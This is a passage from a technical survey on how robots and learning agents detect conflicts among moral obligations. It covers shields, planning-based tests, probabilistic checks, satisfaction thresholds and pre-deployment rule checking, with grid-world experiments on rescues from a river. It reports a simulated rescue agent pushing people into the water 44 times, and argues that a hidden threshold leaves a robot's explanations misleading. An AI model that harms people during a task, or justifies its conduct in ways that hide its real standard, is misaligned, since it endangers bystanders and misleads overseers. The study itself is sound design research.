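Designers may prefer to build a separate shield for each obligation and combine them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) counts two strategies as compatible only if they share at least one permitted action in every state, so checking the present state isn't enough. For two prohibitions, meeting this condition is sufficient, since a robot that always picks a shared action never breaks either. But failing it doesn't prove that the obligations conflict. The two shields may share no action in the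 state next to the man, but a robot on the shore may still be able to meet both obligations if it never has to go there.

### Conflicts among three or more obligations

A care robot has ten minutes to deliver three medicines. Each delivery takes four minutes, and the robot can't stop partway through. It has time for any two deliveries, but all three would take twelve minutes. Suppose the robot starts one delivery immediately.

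| What the test compares | At the start | After 4 minutes | After 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First actions | no conflict | no conflict | conflict |
| Whole trajectories, two obligations at a time | no conflict | conflict | conflict |
| Whole trajectories, all obligations together | conflict | conflict | conflict |

Only the test in the last row gives the correct answer from the start. The others still miss the conflict when the robot could have asked a nurse to take one of the medicines.

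After four minutes, the robot has finished one delivery and has six minutes left for the other two. Either delivery alone would leave two minutes to spare, so a plan for either can begin with waiting, which is the only first action the two plans share. If a shield allowed only shared actions, the robot would wait for two minutes and then report that it had run out of time.

Baum and colleagues apply their test to sets of rules of any size, whereas Dargasz defines a conflict only for two obligations. For the three medicines, the robot should add "not (A and B and C)" to its background facts, which leaves it free to make any two deliveries. If a programmer instead recorded the conflict as three exclusions between pairs, the robot would conclude that it could make only one delivery.

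If A and B conflict, so does every larger set that contains both, so a detector needs to record only the smallest conflicting sets. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that uses these sets, called *minimal unsolvable subsets*, to explain to people why they can't have everything they asked for. No plan achieves all the goals in such a subset, but if any one goal is removed, some plan achieves the rest. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both fall in the evening, so they form the only minimal unsolvable subset.

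A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals that the parent could drop to make the rest achievable, with none dropped needlessly. The parent has two such sets, one containing only dinner and the other only the match. In general, a correction set has to include at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset. Suppose an agent can't meet A, B and C together, and also can't meet C and D together. Dropping C solves both problems. If the agent keeps C, it has to drop D and either A or B.

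A list of minimal unsolvable subsets is more useful than a bare report of a conflict to someone who has to decide what to give up, but the list can get very long. If there are 20 tasks that take four minutes each and only 40 minutes to do them, any 11 tasks form a minimal unsolvable subset, and there are 167,960 ways to choose 11 tasks from 20.

### Conflict as the absence of any plan

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, build the whole-trajectory test into their definition of conflict. They start with a set of values, a description of what each action does and an initial state. The values are formulas in a temporal logic, so they can cover what happens during a plan as well as its final result. There is a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies all the values.

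Grandi and colleagues' definition covers late conflicts and conflicts among three obligations. But it is wider than the usual three conditions for a moral conflict, because it doesn't require that the agent can satisfy each value separately. Under it, a robot with a flat battery and one duty would count as having a moral conflict. They also call a conflict moral when some of the values, such as "do not leave doors open", aren't moral.

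Some conflicts don't depend on the initial state. Grandi and colleagues call a conflict physical if the robot, given what its actions can do, can't satisfy all its values from any initial state. They call it logical if the robot couldn't satisfy them all whatever its actions did, as with "always keep the door open" and "close the door at some point". A designer can look for both kinds without waiting for a particular situation to arise.

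The main example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot has four aims: never do anything dangerous, never annoy anyone, reach its destination, and get there without delay. Away from the theatre, asking fails only the aim of avoiding delay, and sounding the horn fails only the aim of not annoying anyone. No plan achieves all four aims, so they conflict.

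The test on first actions would not detect it. Only asking counts as a delay in this model, so a plan for any of the four aims can begin with doing nothing for a moment.

Once a robot knows that it can't satisfy all its values, it needs to know which of them it could satisfy together. A *contraction* is a subset of the values that some plan satisfies in full. Every plan produces a contraction, even a plan to do nothing, so Grandi and colleagues define two kinds of minimal contraction, where "minimal" refers to how much the robot gives up:

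- A contraction is *qual-minimal* if the robot can't add any of the abandoned values without creating a conflict.
- A contraction is *quant-minimal* if no other contraction keeps a larger number of values.

Away from the theatre, the robot can keep three of its four aims either by asking or by sounding the horn, so both contractions are qual-minimal and quant-minimal. Near the theatre, sounding the horn is dangerous as well as annoying, so the robot keeps only two aims, arriving and avoiding delay. That contraction is still qual-minimal, because the robot can't add safety or politeness to it. It is no longer quant-minimal, because the robot can still keep three aims by asking.

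A qual-minimal contraction is the set that remains after the agent drops a minimal correction set. In the example with A, B, C and D, the qual-minimal contractions are {A, B, D}, {B, C} and {A, C}, and only {A, B, D} is quant-minimal.

Neither definition includes how much a value matters. Grandi and colleagues point out that if "do not kill humans" conflicts with "do not leave the door open", obeying only the first is as good as obeying only the second under both definitions. They add an order of priority to decide which value to obey.

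### What the tests cost

Comparing first actions takes almost no time. The robot can detect a conflict by intersecting the sets for all its obligations once. Finding out which obligations are responsible takes longer, but with six actions a smallest conflicting set never contains more than six obligations, because it needs at most one to rule out each action. The next stage of Baum and colleagues' procedure takes more computation, because it goes through every subset of the rules to find the proper scenarios. The number of subsets doubles with each new rule, so thirty rules have over a billion subsets.

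Most of the computation goes into finding the sets of first actions, which Baum and colleagues take as given. To determine whether a rescue can begin with a move south, the robot has to work out whether it could still complete the rescue after that move, which is itself a planning problem.

Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a conflict, as they define it, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, although the time needed may grow exponentially. The difficulty comes from the number of states. A robot that tracks forty yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible states, and in the worst case it may have to search a large part of them before it can conclude that no plan works.

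Checking whether a contraction is qual-minimal is also PSPACE-complete. The algorithm first confirms that some plan satisfies the contraction, then adds back each abandoned value in turn and tests again for a conflict. Comparing two given plans by the values they satisfy takes only polynomial time. So a robot can quickly check whether its current plan breaks a promise, but showing that every plan would break one can take far more computation. If it stops searching early, it hasn't shown that there is a conflict.

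These are worst-case results, so such detectors can still be practical. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) surveys results like these and concludes that moral reasoning is generally intractable when represented in modal logics, which include temporal and deontic logic. But it points out that researchers have developed algorithms, approximations and heuristics for other problems in PSPACE, and designers who know their problem is in PSPACE may be able to reuse them.

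Checking obligations together takes more computation than checking them one by one, even in a small world, because the robot has to track its progress on all of them at once. Suppose the world has 1,000 states and each of five obligations has four stages. Checking each obligation separately involves 4,000 combinations of state and stage, or 20,000 for all five. Checking them together involves 1,000 × 4⁵ combinations, or just over a million. A modern computer can easily handle a million, but each additional four-stage obligation multiplies the number by four.

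### When outcomes are uncertain

So far the robot has known what its actions will lead to. Suppose instead that on each turn there is a 30% chance that the person on the bridge will step off, and that the robot can wait three turns before it is too late to start the rescue. The answer now depends on what the detector computes:

- Some possible course of events meets both obligations, so a test that looks for one successful trajectory finds no conflict.
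- The robot can't guarantee that it will meet both, so a test that requires a guarantee reports a conflict.
- The person steps off in time with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the robot can meet both obligations with that probability.

The probability is the most informative of these answers, and here the other two follow from it because it is neither 0 nor 1. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, show how to compute it for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. They write each norm as a formula in temporal logic and translate it into an automaton that tracks whether the robot is still on course to obey the norm. They combine these automata with a model of the world that gives the probability of each outcome, then calculate the highest probability of obeying all the norms under any policy.

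If no policy can obey all the norms, the probability of obeying them all is zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that the calculation then gives the robot no guidance, because every policy does equally badly. They therefore let the robot suspend norms for a penalty, which resolves conflicts rather than detecting them.

A probability of zero doesn't always indicate a conflict, however. One of the robot's norms is to keep all the rooms clean at all times, but it shares them with a human who makes messes at random. If there is a 1% chance of a mess at each step, the chance of getting through 500 steps without one is below 1%, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The robot can't obey this norm even if it has no others. A detector should therefore calculate the highest probability of meeting each obligation alone before calculating it for all of them together. The obligations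 conflict if each can be met alone but the probability of meeting them all is zero.

In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) ask whether a single strategy can meet each of several requirements with at least a given probability. In their example, an agent has two targets and three actions. The first action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. The second action reaches the second target with probability 0.8 and never reaches the first. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If the agent must reach each target with probability at least 0.5, the third action meets both requirements. If the required probability is 0.6, the agent can satisfy either requirement but not both, even if it chooses among the actions at random. Designers can use Storm, an existing program for checking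 probabilistic models, to look for one strategy that satisfies several properties, as *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains.

But setting a separate probability for each obligation can hide a conflict. A robot that can save only one of two swimmers can toss a coin and save each with probability 0.5. A robot that has made ten promises and can keep any nine of them can pick one at random to break. It then keeps each promise with probability 0.9 but never keeps all ten, so a detector that required a probability of 0.9 for each promise would report no conflict. To detect the conflict, a designer needs the probability of keeping all the promises together, which Kasenberg and Scheutz compute. The separate probabilities can still show how much of one obligation the agent would have to sacrifice for another.

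Etessami and colleagues also show that a successful strategy may need memory and random choices, so a detector that ignores this can raise false alarms. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has to visit a patient at each end. A policy that gives it one fixed action for each position always sends it the same way from the middle, so it never visits both patients. A detector that searched only such policies would report a conflict, although the robot could visit one patient, remember that it had done so, and then go to the other.

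Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states. This is consistent with the result of Grandi and colleagues, who measure input size by the length of a compact description, because the number of states can be exponential in that length. The running time is also doubly exponential in the length of the temporal-logic formulas in the worst case, but this is true even for a single formula, and in typical applications the formulas are far smaller than the model.

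The robot may also be uncertain about the present state of the world. In Dargasz's bridge worlds, the robot doesn't normally see how long a person in the water has left, so it can't tell whether it has time to wait. Suppose it knows that the bridge will be clear in three turns and thinks there is a 40% chance that the person will last that long. Then there is a 60% chance that its obligations conflict, and it should report that figure instead of a yes or a no.

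## How the standard for meeting an obligation makes a conflict appear or disappear

A duty to rescue someone from the water may require the robot to take the fastest route at once, to do reasonably well, to get there before they drown, or just to get them out at some point. A *satisfaction criterion* is the rule that determines which behaviour counts as meeting an obligation. Two detectors that use the same obligations, model of the world and test can still give different results about whether there is a conflict if their satisfaction criteria differ.

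Suppose a woman is in the water beyond the bridge and a man is standing on it. The robot must not push him in. It needs five turns to rescue her, counted from when he leaves, or from now if it pushes its way past him. Whether the two duties conflict depends on how long he stays and on what counts as a rescue:

| What counts as a rescue | He leaves after 1 turn | After 7 turns | After 12 turns | Never |
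|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible (5 turns) | conflict | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| Well enough (within 10 turns) | none | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| Before she drowns (within 15 turns) | none | none | conflict | conflict |
| Eventually | none | none | none | conflict |

The last row only makes sense if she can't climb out but isn't in danger of drowning.

### When only the best action counts

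Dargasz divides obligations into *moral goals*, such as rescuing someone, and *moral constraints*, such as not pushing anyone. A robot can respect a constraint with any action that is unlikely enough to break it. The standard for goals is much stricter. She argues that rescuing someone sooner is morally better, so the robot ought to make its best effort. She therefore counts only the action that her trained rescue network picks as meeting the goal.

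If each goal allows only one action, two goals conflict whenever their policies pick different actions. Dargasz imagines a person and an animal drowning in different places, with the animal closer to the robot. The robot has one rule for rescuing persons and another for rescuing animals, and the two policies send it to different places. It therefore finds a conflict, even if it has plenty of time to save the animal and then the person. She adds that a general duty to rescue all living beings would probably also conflict with the duty to rescue persons, because the quickest way to save everyone starts with the animal.

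Permitting only one action can also cause false alarms when two routes are equally fast. If the policy happens to pick the western bridge and someone is standing there, the robot reports a conflict even though the eastern bridge is clear.

An early rescue is better, but a later one isn't necessarily a breach of duty. Vallentyne relied on the same distinction between what is ideal and what is obligatory in replying to Conee.

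Constraints have satisfaction criteria too. In her experiments, the moral judge is a program whose fixed rules require the robot to stay off the bridge whenever someone else is on it, and to stop if it is already there. The robot's own network learned only to avoid collisions. If a man at the far end of the bridge is walking away, a rescue across the bridge conflicts with the duty to him by the judge's standard, but by the robot's standard it does so only when the robot's next move would hit him. The judge's rules also require the robot to save whoever fell in first, while the robot goes to whoever is nearest. The judge then "corrects" the robot's reasons, although the robot already has the right ones and only acts on them differently.

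### An experiment with two agents

Dargasz tested her reason-based agent in a seven-by-seven grid world with one bridge. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the southern shore, reaches a dangerous spot and falls in. A person in the water drowns after 15 turns, a limit hidden from the agent, and every collision on the bridge pushes someone in. The judge had taught the agent that rescuing someone takes priority over not pushing someone in.

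She compared it with a multi-objective agent, whose single combined reward she set with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues called *ethical embedding*. The reward has the form R₀ + w(R_N + R_E). Here R₀ rewards deliveries, R_N is a penalty for breaking a norm, such as pushing someone, and R_E is a reward for praiseworthy acts, such as rescues. An algorithm looks for the smallest weight w at which every policy that maximises the whole sum also maximises its moral part. If the robot always began in the same state, a weight of 0.53 was enough. To cover every state, the weight had to rise to 3.56, because the robot might be one step from its destination when it had to turn back for a rescue. (She reports training the agent with 3.45, which is slightly too low for the guarantee to hold.)

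The weight multiplies both the penalty and the moral reward, so it affects how morality compares with delivering parcels, but not how pushing someone compares with rescuing someone. The designer determines that second comparison by choosing the sizes of R_N and R_E. In ethical embedding, an agent meets the standard by achieving the highest total moral score, which it can do while breaching one of its obligations.

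Each agent then went through 1,000 test episodes:

| | Reason-based agent | Multi-objective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed in | 44 | 0 |
| Conflicts reported | 44 | has no detector |

Both agents rescued everyone who needed help. The multi-objective agent made 243 more rescues because more of its episodes lasted until someone fell in. It had learned where the person on the shore would fall, and it went there and waited before making its delivery. The reason-based agent had no reason to go there until someone was in the water, so it often finished its delivery first, which ended the episode before anyone fell.

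The difference in pushes matters more. The reason-based agent pushed someone into the water to save one turn. When someone was in the multi-objective agent's way, it waited a turn for the bridge to clear, then carried out the rescue. Dargasz confirms that there was enough time for this in the dilemma she examined. The two duties therefore conflicted if the robot had to rescue the person as fast as possible, but not if it only had to arrive before the person drowned.

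A strict criterion produces more reports of conflict. Here that made the robot less cautious, because once it had found a conflict, its priority for rescue permitted the push. The results don't prove that all 44 pushes were avoidable, because the multi-objective agent was often already waiting on the southern shore and may have met fewer situations of this kind.

Dargasz defends the reason-based agent's behaviour because its judge didn't know how long people survive in the water, and so had good reason to hurry. She considers the multi-objective agent's waiting a form of overfitting, in which the agent had learned a peculiarity of its training world that might not hold elsewhere. In another experiment, she moved the dangerous spot in a world with two bridges. A multi-objective agent that had trained with the old spot then made only 61 rescues in 791 episodes. Her reason-based agent also did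 badly, with 99 rescues in 396 episodes, because its rescue network kept sending it to the old spot. Both agents failed mainly at finding the person, so these results are little evidence of whether the multi-objective agent could judge how long to wait.

Her evidence comes from a single master's thesis and a tiny world in which people follow fixed routes and a program acts as the judge. It shows that changing the criterion can remove a conflict, but not how often this would happen to a delivery robot in a city.

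### Setting a threshold

Dargasz suggests a way to relax her criterion. A designer could set a threshold τ and count any action as meeting the duty if its expected result for the rescue is above τ, even if another action would do better. This is *satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough. If τ is low enough, waiting first and then rescuing meets the duty, and the robot "would no longer detect a moral conflict".

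Suppose a woman in the water has a 10% risk of drowning on each turn, and the robot is three turns away. A man is blocking the bridge and will step off after one turn. If the robot goes now, it pushes him into the water and saves her with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. If it waits, it saves her with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

| Threshold | Going now (0.729) | Waiting one turn (0.656) | Result |
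|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | too low | too low | the robot can't meet the duty to rescue |
| 0.70 | enough | too low | conflict |
| 0.65 | enough | enough | no conflict |

The river, the man and the woman are the same in all three rows. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 creates a conflict, because the robot can now meet a duty that it could not meet before. Lowering it again to 0.65 removes the conflict.

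The result is also sensitive to small changes in the facts. If the risk of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, the chance of success after waiting falls to 0.89⁴, or about 0.627, and the conflict returns at a threshold of 0.65. Dargasz criticises agents that learn from a combined reward because this same change could suddenly alter their behaviour although it hardly matters morally, but her own threshold has the same problem.

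A designer could instead set a relative threshold, such as 85% of the best available chance. Waiting one turn preserves 90% of the best chance when the risk is 10%, and 89% when it is 11%, however far away the woman is. Both figures exceed 85%, so there would be no conflict in either case. But the best available action always passes a relative threshold, so the robot would never find that a rescue was impossible, and it could count an attempt with almost no chance of success as fully meeting its duty.

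The threshold can also fail if the robot applies it afresh on every turn. Suppose the man stays where he is and the robot always estimates its chances on the assumption that it will set off next turn. As long as the woman is still alive, the estimate stays the same, so waiting passes the threshold of 0.65 each time. The robot could wait five times without ever reporting a conflict, although the chance of a rescue, measured from the start, would have fallen to 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. To prevent this, the detector has to measure the chance from the moment the duty arose, counting the time already lost.

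Another difficulty is that an expected reward isn't the same as a chance of success. Dargasz trained her rescue network with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value with each turn of delay. A certain rescue that the robot completes with its tenth action therefore scores 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A rescue that it completes with its first action, but only with probability 0.5, scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.45 on these scores, the robot would accept the uncertain rescue and reject the certain one. If the designer wants a threshold on the chance of success, the robot needs a separate estimate without discounting.

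### Thresholds for causing harm

The other duty has a threshold as well. The robot's shield blocks an action if a network estimates that the risk of pushing someone in is above 0.8. This worked in the original world, where every collision pushed someone in. The estimate was close to 1 for most collisions, but between 0.81 and 0.85 in three of the states that Dargasz lists. With a cut-off of 0.85, the shield would have treated the collisions in those three states as safe, even though they were certain to push someone in.

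She also ran the agent in worlds where a collision pushes someone in only half the time. Each episode began in the position where the two duties conflict, and she varied the risk of drowning:

| Risk of drowning per turn | Conflicts reported | People pushed in | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 456 | 761 |
| 0.11 | 1,000 | 458 | 719 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 450 | 413 |

The robot found a conflict every time because it still used the network from the original world, which estimated the risk of pushing the man into the river at almost 1. A more accurate network would have estimated the risk at 0.5. This is below the cut-off of 0.8, so the shield would have let the robot drive at the man, and the detector would have found no conflict despite the 50% risk. Dargasz didn't test this, but it follows from how the cut-off works.

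Designers don't have to be equally strict about both duties. Dargasz contrasts "no one ever drowns" with "the robot never pushes anyone in". The robot can ensure the first only by intervening, whereas the second would hold even if the robot weren't there. Some philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A designer who agrees should tolerate a much smaller risk of the robot pushing someone in than of it arriving too late to save someone.

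The number of reported conflicts also stayed the same while successful rescues fell from 76% to 41%, because a criterion that requires only the best action ignores that action's chance of success. If the duty to rescue required at least a 0.7 chance of success, the robot could meet it in the first two rows by going at once. In the last row, it couldn't meet that duty, so a detector should report an impossible duty instead of a conflict.

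No agent that waits has gone through these tests, but a rough calculation suggests how many rescues would have been lost by waiting. If the man always stepped off after one turn, and that turn carried the same risk of drowning as any other, the 761 rescues would fall to about 685 and the 413 to about 289. The robot would have given up about 76 rescues in one case and 124 in the other to avoid about 450 pushes.

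Dargasz couldn't use ethical embedding for comparison here, because the algorithm requires every action to have one certain result. Her results for the random worlds are also hard to compare with those for the original one. She writes that only the randomness changed, but in her lists of settings the original world has one bridge and a seven-by-seven grid, while the random worlds have three bridges and a nine-by-nine grid.

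### When a conflict rightly disappears

If you promise to return a book by Friday and your child falls ill on Tuesday, you can stay at home that day and still keep your promise. A detector that encoded the promise as "return the book today" would wrongly report a conflict. Correcting the criterion to "by Friday" removes the conflict without lowering the standard, because Friday was the deadline you agreed to.

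Rescues don't have an agreed date, so it is harder to know what the duty demands. One way to find out is to imagine the case without the competing duty. Suppose the bridge is empty and the robot stands still for one turn for no reason. If that would fail the woman in the water, then waiting for the man also breaches the duty to rescue her. His safety may justify the breach, but the two duties still conflict. If the idle turn would be acceptable, then waiting for the man is acceptable too, and the duties don't conflict.

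In the illustration, an idle turn lowers the woman's chance of survival by about seven percentage points. Hardly anyone would accept that without a reason, so a designer who sets the threshold at 0.65 has lowered the standard to remove the conflict. In Dargasz's original world, by contrast, an idle turn only keeps the woman in the water slightly longer, provided the robot is certain to reach her in time. It is reasonable to say that the duties don't conflict in that world, although an earlier rescue would still be better.

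To detect conflicts between pro tanto obligations, a system needs to know what each one requires before anybody weighs them. A designer might object that the duty was always to rescue people as fast as possible *without pushing anyone*, so there was never a conflict. But whoever defines the duty this way has already weighed the two duties, decided that the man's safety comes first, and written that decision into the meaning of "rescue", where the detector can't find it.

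For a looser criterion to be legitimate, the robot must also be able to tell, in the environment where it will work, that it has time to wait. The multi-objective agent relied on a hidden time limit that never changed. Dargasz notes that a robot in the real world could use visible signs, such as whether the person in the water is calm or struggling frantically.

A threshold's history is also useful evidence. If the operators lowered the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 because the robot kept reporting conflicts, they should have to show that the duty requires only 0.65 even when nothing competes with it.

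### Keeping the threshold in view

In machine learning, a *hyperparameter* is a setting that people choose rather than one the agent learns. Dargasz calls her threshold an "ethical hyper-parameter" because it strongly influences how the agent treats people. She argues that the agent should learn it from the moral judge's feedback rather than have programmers set it on their own. It must also remain possible to set no threshold, since not everyone accepts that "good enough" is an appropriate standard for a moral duty.

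A hidden threshold also makes the robot's explanations misleading. Suppose its threshold is low, and it is waiting at the bridge while a woman struggles in the water. Its reasons are that it ought to rescue her and ought not to push the man, and it counts itself as doing both. Someone on the shore who sees it standing still would also need to know the threshold to understand why it counts waiting as part of a rescue. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which describes another agent built on Horty's logic, claims that inferences from reasons "*are* explicit justifications", but in this case the explanation is incomplete without the threshold.

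Dargasz therefore prefers to put the threshold into the rules themselves. She uses Horty's *variable priority default theories*, in which some rules determine the priority of others. The duty to rescue still means "as fast as possible", but the robot gets two more rules:

- If some action that pushes nobody keeps the expected result of the rescue above the threshold, not pushing has priority.
- Otherwise, rescuing has priority.

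In the illustration with a threshold of 0.65, the robot would still detect a conflict between the fastest rescue and the duty not to push. It would then wait, and could explain that waiting leaves a 66% chance of saving the woman, which is above its threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, it would detect the same conflict and go at once. The threshold now affects only how the robot resolves the conflict, and no longer whether it finds one. (Anyone who implements these rules should follow Dargasz's explanation and not her formulas, which give the two priorities the wrong way round.)

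Another remedy is to split the duty to rescue. Dargasz considers giving the robot a duty to rescue people before they drown, which ranks above the duty not to push, and a duty to rescue them as fast as possible, which ranks below it.

| Situation | Rescue before she drowns | Don't push | Rescue as fast as possible | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is time to wait | met | met | breached | waits, then rescues |
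| There is no time to wait | met | breached | met | pushes past the man |
| She is stuck but can't drown | doesn't apply | met | breached | waits, then rescues |

This gives a more useful report than a single duty. When there is time to wait, the detector detects only a conflict between speed and the man's safety. When there is no time, it detects that someone's life is at stake. Dargasz warns against keeping only the duty to rescue people before they drown, because a robot with only that duty would have no reason to help someone stuck in the water but in no danger.

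This works only if the duty to rescue her before she drowns permits every action that still leaves a timely rescue possible. If a programmer treated the duty as another moral goal with a single permitted action, the robot would again find a conflict whenever the fastest route was blocked.

The split doesn't resolve the case in which the woman can't drown and the man never leaves the bridge. The duty not to push then always outranks the duty to be quick, so the robot waits for ever. A separate duty to rescue her *eventually* would reveal the conflict, but such duties are unusually hard to check. Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. When an agent violates a safety property, there is a moment after which nothing it does can put things right, such as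 the moment when the woman drowns. The duty to rescue her eventually is a liveness property. A rescue could still follow any finite delay, so the robot's records alone can't prove that it has breached this duty, however long it has waited. To establish a breach, a designer needs either a deadline or a model of the world that rules out every future rescue.

Dargasz also shows that treating a duty without a deadline as urgent can restrict an agent unnecessarily. In one of her worlds, a person is stuck in the water but can't drown. The robot can take the shortest route to that person or a slightly longer one that lets it deliver its parcel on the way. Both kinds of agent took the shortest route. She thinks the detour was probably permissible, and a duty to rescue the person eventually would allow it.

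### Varying the standard as a check

Since no single threshold is obviously right, a designer can try a range of them and see where the result changes. This takes little extra computation because the detector can reuse the robot's estimates of each plan's chance of completing the rescue and risk of pushing someone for every threshold.

Suppose that, in the illustration, going now also carries a 50% risk of pushing the man in. A conflict then exists only if the threshold for a rescue lies between 0.656 and 0.729 and the highest permitted risk of a push is below 0.5. A report that includes these limits is much more informative than "no conflict". If every threshold that the responsible people would defend gives the same answer, they can rely on that answer. If they would accept either 0.65 or 0.70 as the rescue threshold, and the two give different answers, the detector should report that the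 result depends on the standard.

Varying the threshold doesn't show which value to choose. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes a similar point about multi-objective learning, which can find a set of efficient trade-offs between several aims but doesn't determine which trade-off an agent should use.

The designer also has to decide whether the agent must meet the standard every time or only on average. Dargasz's reason-based agent pushed 44 people into the water in 1,000 episodes, an average of 0.044 per episode. If its duty were to push no more than 0.05 people per episode on average, it would have met that duty while rescuing everyone who fell in. A detector that used this standard would find no conflict, although the agent pushed someone in every time its duties clashed.

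Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which unethical actions earn extra points. In one task, an agent can get food easily by killing harmless animals or more slowly by farming. The agents balance an ethical rule against the game score rather than against another moral duty, but the problem with averages is the same.

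If G is an agent's record in one episode, consisting of its game score and its violations, and u is a function that gives the record a value, there are two ways to judge the agent:

- u(E[G]) averages the records over many episodes and then values the average.
- E[u(G)] values each episode separately and then averages the values.

If u is a weighted sum, as in ethical embedding, applying it to the average over episodes gives the same result as applying it to each episode and then averaging. The results can differ if u includes a limit. Suppose the limit is one violation per episode. One agent commits exactly one in every episode, and another commits none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth. Both average one violation per episode, so both pass if the designer applies the limit to the average, but only the first passes if the designer applies it to each episode.

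Singh and colleagues compared several training methods at different weights and limits. They couldn't tell the methods apart by average scores and average violations alone. They then compared agents with similar scores, using a limit of one violation. In the worst tenth of their episodes, agents trained with a limit on every episode averaged 1.04 violations, compared with 1.14 for agents trained with a limit on the average and 2.20 for agents trained with a weighted sum. These figures come from only three training runs for each setting, and even the best method doesn't guarantee that an agent stays within its limit. But they support checking a moral standard episode by episode because, as Singh and colleagues point out, good conduct in one episode doesn't undo the harm done to a creature in another.

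## Checking a set of rules for conflicts before deployment

A robot that checks its obligations while it works may discover a conflict too late to avoid it. If its designers have written the obligations as rules, they can search the rules for conflicts before anyone uses the robot, while there is still time to ask doctors, lawyers and patients how to resolve them. The designers don't know which situations the robot will face, so they have to look for any situation in which it couldn't obey all its rules.

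### Rules that always clash and rules that sometimes clash

Suppose a care robot has two rules about curtains:

- When the user asks for open curtains and is dressed, open them within 30 minutes.
- When the user asks for open curtains, do not open them for 40 minutes.

Whenever a dressed user asks, the robot has to break one of these rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, call this a *vacuous conflict*, because the rule about dressed users can never apply without the robot breaking some rule. A *situational conflict* arises only in some of the cases where a rule applies. They illustrate it with another artificial pair:

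- When the robot calls for support, it opens the curtains within 40 minutes.
- When a dressed user asks for open curtains, it does not open them for 30 minutes.

If the robot calls for support at minute 1 and the user asks at minute 11, the robot must open the curtains by minute 41 but is banned from opening them until after minute 41. If the user asks at minute 5, the ban ends at minute 35 and there is no conflict. A robot that opened the curtains before the user asked would also avoid the conflict, but the rules allow it to delay, and designers would want to know that.

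A *solver* is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To test for a vacuous conflict, the solver looks for one course of events in which the rule applies and the robot obeys every rule. If none exists, the designers have found a conflict. To test for a situational conflict, the solver has to find a situation from which *every* continuation breaks some rule, which is much harder. Finding one compliant course of events is little evidence that no such situation exists, because the rules may still clash elsewhere.

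### A fall, and consent that comes too late

Consider a care robot that must call for help within two minutes of a fall, but must not call without the person's consent. Its designers assume that the person always consents within five minutes. Let c be the time of consent and k the time of the call, both in minutes after the fall:

1. The duty to call requires 0 ≤ k ≤ 2.
2. The duty to get consent first requires k ≥ c.
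3. The designers' assumption is that 0 ≤ c ≤ 5.

If a designer asks the solver for any values that satisfy all three lines, it may return c = 1 and k = 1, and the rules will look consistent. But the robot chooses only k. The designer should ask whether there is a value of c, within the limits in line 3, for which no value of k satisfies lines 1 and 2. Any c above 2 will do, so the solver might return this situation:

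- Minute 0: the person falls and the robot asks for consent.
- Minute 2: the person hasn't answered, and the time for calling runs out.
- Minute 5: the person consents.

There are several ways to change the rules:

| Repair | Consent at minute 5 | No answer at all | Refusal in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow five minutes for the call | no conflict | conflict | conflict |
| Permit a call after one minute without an answer | no conflict | no conflict | conflict |
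| The same, and cancel the duty to call if the person refuses in that minute | no conflict | no conflict | no conflict |

Allowing five minutes removes the conflict the solver found but leaves an injured person on the floor for longer. Line 3 assumed that there would be no refusal or silence, so the solver could not have returned either one, and someone had to notice that the assumption was wrong.

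A single situation can also mislead the people making the repair. If they see only the case with consent at minute 5, they may not realise that the trouble starts just after minute 2. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing Conflicts in Goal-Driven Requirements Engineering*, therefore look for a *boundary condition*, which is a general description of the circumstances in which several goals clash. It has to meet three requirements:

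- Given what the designers know about the world, the goals are inconsistent whenever the condition holds.
- If the designers drop any one of the goals, the others are consistent with the condition.
- The condition can actually occur.

In the care robot's case, the boundary condition is that consent comes more than two minutes after the fall. Like the first two conditions for a moral conflict, the second requirement excludes goals that are impossible on their own. Van Lamsweerde and colleagues give an example about shared resources, such as library books. Readers want to keep a book for as long as they need it, and the library wants it back within a fixed period. The boundary condition is that someone still needs the book when the period ends. Once the designers have described the boundary condition, they can try to prevent it, for instance by buying a second copy, or they can weaken one of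 the goals.

### From written rules to a formula

SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that they express, are short instructions in a restricted language close to English. Getir Yaman and colleagues introduced the language in 2023, with a program for checking it. Each rule has a trigger and a response, and may have a time limit and exceptions that begin with "unless". Feng and colleagues check a set of these rules as follows:

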